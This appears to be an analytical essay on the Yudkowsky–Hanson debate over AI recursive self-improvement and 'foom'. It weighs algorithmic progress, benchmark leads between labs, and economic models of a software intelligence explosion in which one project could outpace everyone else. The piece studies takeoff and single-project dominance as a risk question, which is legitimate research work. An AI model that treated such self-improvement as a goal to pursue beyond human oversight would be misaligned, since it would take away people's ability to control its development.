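Yudkowsky's main reason for treating minds as a special case was recursion, which he explained in 2008 with the example of a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the same amount arrives every year and the total received grows linearly, as y = mt. Reinvesting the interest makes each year's earnings proportional to the amount already built up, so dy/dt = my and y grows exponentially, as e^(mt). More generally, recursion replaces y = f(t), where output depends on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of growth depends on the output so far.

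He argued that human history contains only part of this loop. Natural selection built brains, brains produced science, and science helped people build bridges, but no scientist has yet used a discovery to rewrite the brain's circuits. An AI might be asked to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it succeeds, it can install the new method in itself and start the next task with a better memory.

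Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or explode, though he did not think anyone could predict a real AI's growth by solving such an equation. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run, may make its own code 50% faster once and then be unable to improve it further. Lenat's Eurisko improved some of its own rules before it stopped making progress. Growth would continue at a pace humans could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate, which Yudkowsky considered very unlikely.

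The mathematics also allows growth that neither stalls nor explodes. If dy/dt is proportional to the square root of y, for instance, y eventually grows with the square of time. Yudkowsky's argument about speed is stronger. A mind that did what a human brain does, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, so progress that felt gradual to it could still look like an explosion to us. However, waiting for experiments, factories and other people would slow it down.

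Recursion by itself also doesn't distinguish minds from cities. The growth equation that Bettencourt and colleagues derived for cities has the same recursive form, but it leaves out constraints that slow the growth of real cities. A self-improving AI might not face such constraints, though we can't infer that from the equation.

The recursive argument is still widespread. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls it "almost the default story of AI progress". Reed accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automated research is enough to produce superintelligence.

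Hanson mainly doubted that recursion would favor a single project. He listed factors that make competitors differ, including "lumpy design". Yudkowsky accepted them all and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Yudkowsky thought recursivity helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he saw no reason why success should build on itself more strongly for AIs than for human teams with tools.

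### One team against everyone else

Hanson developed this doubt in his 2014 post responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought one AI project would probably pull far ahead of the rest of the world within months or years, or even faster. Hanson asked how it could innovate so much faster than everyone else put together. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but if it helps people outside the project nearly as much, the project gains little advantage over them. The project could keep its improvements to itself, but then it would give up the income from selling them.

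He also expected no single improvement to be enough. He defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. He thought a system that innovates well across such a range probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that innovates much better needs better versions of most of them. He compared the lone project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who invents "industry", forges it himself and shows it off in the town square. In his years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

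Hanson's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence. If intelligence is just an average over many separate skills, it follows that nobody can improve it in one place. Yudkowsky thought of it as a machine with a function, "more like a car" than like a city. A car also has thousands of parts, but a better engine makes it faster on every road. Hanson's definition can't rule out that minds have a part like the engine.

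Yudkowsky complained in 2011 that Hanson kept switching between claiming that no vastly better mind is within reach and claiming that many teams would reach it together. Hanson accepted that a box the size of a human brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain. But he denied that there was a shortcut to it, and he expected the many small improvements along the way to leak. He said that firms try to keep secrets, but employees change jobs and researchers talk at conferences. Yudkowsky answered that organizations that spend enough on secrecy, such as the National Security Agency, succeed. He also observed that AI projects of the time mostly wrote their own code and shared little, much as species don't share genes. Hanson expected this to change once AI became an industry with common standards and suppliers.

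Leaks don't always help Hanson's side of the argument. An audience member pointed out that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of connected knowledge. The single insight that puts a team 147-fold ahead may fit on a page, so the team's lead could be huge but short. A thousand small improvements that all depend on each other are much harder to copy, even for someone who can see them all. New York's street plan is public, yet the city has kept its lead over most others for generations.

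A commenter under the city post did "bite the bullet" and offered a historical example of a place that took off. The British Empire, and the multinational corporations that grew out of it, were "limited FOOMs due to architectural insights". The unsigned reply was that this amounts to a few unusually lumpy innovations among many small gains, "which is what I say". If Hanson wrote the reply, his position allows for some large insights and denies only that they usually dominate. That is easier to defend but gives less reassurance, because a foom needs to happen only once. The empire took centuries to build. Speaking about the Industrial Revolution in 2011, Hanson granted that northern Europe came close to taking over the world, but noted that the revolution's early centers, such as Edinburgh, had needed the larger economy around them.

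In the same debate he said that large nations and large cities can grow larger because they start out large. If minds are like cities, a newcomer with a clever plan and little knowledge has almost no chance of overtaking the world. An organization that already has most of the knowledge, computers and users is in a much better position, so its rivals have far less reason to be reassured by the argument from details.

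## What AI progress since 2010 shows about big insights and lone leaders

In September 2019, Hanson gave some evidence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that progress usually comes in small steps. Most academic papers get few citations, and the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total. This pattern is about the same in every field. Hanson said research on innovation in general finds many small improvements and an occasional bigger one. For example, the performance of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 rises in a fairly smooth curve.

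Citations are a poor measure of what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. A citation counts the same whether the idea saves 1% or 99% of the computation needed to train a model, and a citation pattern common to every field may reflect how academics cite rather than how fields advance. How well programs perform is better evidence. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Grace of several decades of work on chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed about 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements. This supports Hanson, though only for narrow tasks.

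He also said in 2019 that examples of "big, lumpy innovations that made a big difference" to a system's performance could change his mind. Language models probably provide one such example.

### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They varied the parts of a small modern model one at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the computation by a factor of less than 1.5, and a handful by a factor close to 2 or higher. Multiplying the separate factors gives 21.7, but all the changes together,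 including the move to a new architecture, reduced the computation by a factor of only 7.9, because small improvements partly overlap.

That leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some changes matter more in larger models. The main candidate was the transformer, a 2017 architecture that relates all the words in a passage to each other at once. It replaced the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. If the trend continues up to the amount of computation developers used in 2023, the advantage grows to 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text, multiplies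 that gain by 3.7. Everything else they counted multiplies it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

Because the factors multiply, logarithms give the fairest comparison. For example, two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each contributes half of it. By this measure, the transformer accounts for log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%, of the gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%. The 3,360-fold total is smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. Even if that whole remainder came from small details, the transformer would account for 59% of the gain they estimate.

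The weak point is the extrapolation from tiny models to enormous ones. If large LSTMs do better than extrapolating from small ones implies, 352 is too high. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% up or down, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the gain. Their total also leaves out improvements in training data and everything since 2023, including most of the work on models that reason at length before they answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of text. Such work looks much more like Hanson's "getting lots of details right".

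Progress in AI architecture has been lumpier than Hanson expected, but the largest advance, the transformer, did not produce a lone leader. Google's researchers published it, and their competitors built on it. A small team would have gained much less from the transformer, because its advantage depends heavily on computing power. With only 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20. A team working at that scale might not have noticed how good the new architecture was. Over about the same period, the computation that developers used grew by seven orders of magnitude, while algorithmic efficiency grew by a little over four.

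Today's language models fit neither man's picture from 2008. Their design is fairly simple, with many layers of the same few components. Training adjusts billions of parameters, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well, most of it written by people. Hanson was right that a capable mind contains a vast amount of detail, but he thought people would have to build it up themselves, as Lenat's staff did for Cyc. As Yudkowsky thought, a compact design could learn about almost everything, though it needs far more computers and human writing than he expected. If training can find the right details, nobody has to know them in advance, which is a serious problem for the city post's case against blank-slate design.

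### How far ahead the leader is

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which can be used to estimate how far ahead a model is. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is worth about four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week, since by 17 November Epoch had tested OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and found it roughly level with Fable 5.2.

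Earlier leads were small too. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Since Epoch has scored GPT-6 Astra at both 166 and 169, a gap of two or three points means little. The ranking also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it bad at software engineering.

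The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed models. This is roughly what Hanson predicted about rivals, at least among organizations with enough computing power to benefit from new algorithms.

Public scores can also understate a company's lead. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, and if one of them kept its best model for its own research, its public scores would not reflect that model. This would matter most if that model were good at improving AI.

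### Many small gains, made faster

A project could get far ahead of its rivals without any great insight if it made small improvements much faster than they did. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a view now common among people who work on AI and its safety. They expect that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that this feedback will dramatically speed up progress. This view keeps Yudkowsky's idea of recursive self-improvement but doesn't require a deep theory of minds.

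Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the idea, which they called a "software intelligence explosion", in a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers and the number of computers stays the same. More efficient software lets those computers run more automated researchers, which improve the software further, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency.

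The condition follows from a standard economic model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues also use:

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the software's efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the long run, each doubling of effort doubles efficiency λ/β times. If twice the efficiency allows twice as many automated researchers, R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. With β at 1.25, each takes about 19% longer, so growth keeps slowing and the explosion isn't sustained.

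Hanson's step from small improvements to small leads works only if everyone improves at a similar speed. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms for the main stage of training became about three times as efficient each year, which is equivalent to about 220 of the 0.5% improvements used in the earlier example. At that pace, a four-month lead amounts to 73 improvements, or an advantage of about 44%. Now suppose that one company automates its research and makes 2,120 improvements in a year while its rivals make 220. Working nearly ten times as fast for a year puts it 1,900 improvements ahead, which makes its software about 13,000 times as efficient as theirs (1.005^1900).

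Rivals would try to copy the improvements, but the faster the leader improves, the further behind a given delay leaves them. At the ordinary pace, a rival that copies everything a month late is about 10% behind. If the leader makes 2,120 improvements a year, the same delay puts the rival behind by a factor of 2.4. The rivals' best protection is to automate their own research at about the same time, and the small gaps between public models suggest they could. In that case, the explosion would be fast but not local.

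A shortage of computing power may keep the speedup from starting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a lab ran ten times as many automated researchers on the same computers, each would get a tenth as much computing for experiments. They might choose their experiments better, but nobody knows how far good judgment can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025 and got inconclusive results. The findings about transformers also suggest that new algorithms may bring much smaller gains if the amount of computing stops growing.

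Progress could also stall because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computation, and automated researchers can improve only one. Even if they reduce that process's computation to zero, training still needs half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at problems where it can check the answer easily, so they find it plausible that progress will accelerate first in fields such as software and mathematics.

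They also calculated that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since February 2025 is 9%. It is based on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points (4^(1/16) is about 1.09). Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

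Other evidence points to rapid growth in the use of AI for AI research:

- Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- They also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. The model Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
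- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures the resources it uses rather than what it gains from them. The comparison of research decisions is more worrying for Hanson's position, because choosing what to try next is one of the things that was supposed to require a large community of human researchers. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no such explosion is imminent, and Smith (2026) doubts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that discussions of AI safety should revolve around one.

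### How the forecasts have fared

Hanson's record has been mixed since 2016, when a writer at Econlib thought he had won the foom debate. Most of the relevant evidence did not exist then.

Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeded mainly when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. Since 2010, the computation used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold every year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Better algorithms have also mattered a great deal, but the benefits of the most important one became clear only with all that hardware.

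Hanson was also mostly right that AI projects would come to share more. Most leading language models now use some form of the transformer, and researchers can often use an improvement to it in several fields. Passing on what a model has learned is harder, and companies usually train a new model instead of merging the knowledge of two old ones.

Yudkowsky did better on Cyc and on where AI would come from, since machine learning has advanced enormously while brain emulation remains remote.

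Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero showed. This 2017 program learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence that a good architecture can do without centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools. Language models have since strengthened his case, because they are much more general than a Go program and learn from a large part of what humans have written.

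Hanson's forecast of timing looks much worse. He said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that the AI boom then did not seem different from earlier ones. He reasoned that steady progress would give plenty of warning, since a field that is only halfway to its goal is unlikely to cover the rest in five years. But progress can be both steady and fast. AI systems still fall short of people in some ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard for an employee. Even so, a forecast of a century is hard to defend when AI already does a growing share of AI research.

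Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias in September and October 2026 were mostly about morality and cultural drift. In "Don't Other AIs", posted on 25 September, he objects to fears of AI for reasons that have little to do with cities or lumpy innovation. He thinks people disagree about the danger largely because some are quicker to see AIs as an alien "them".
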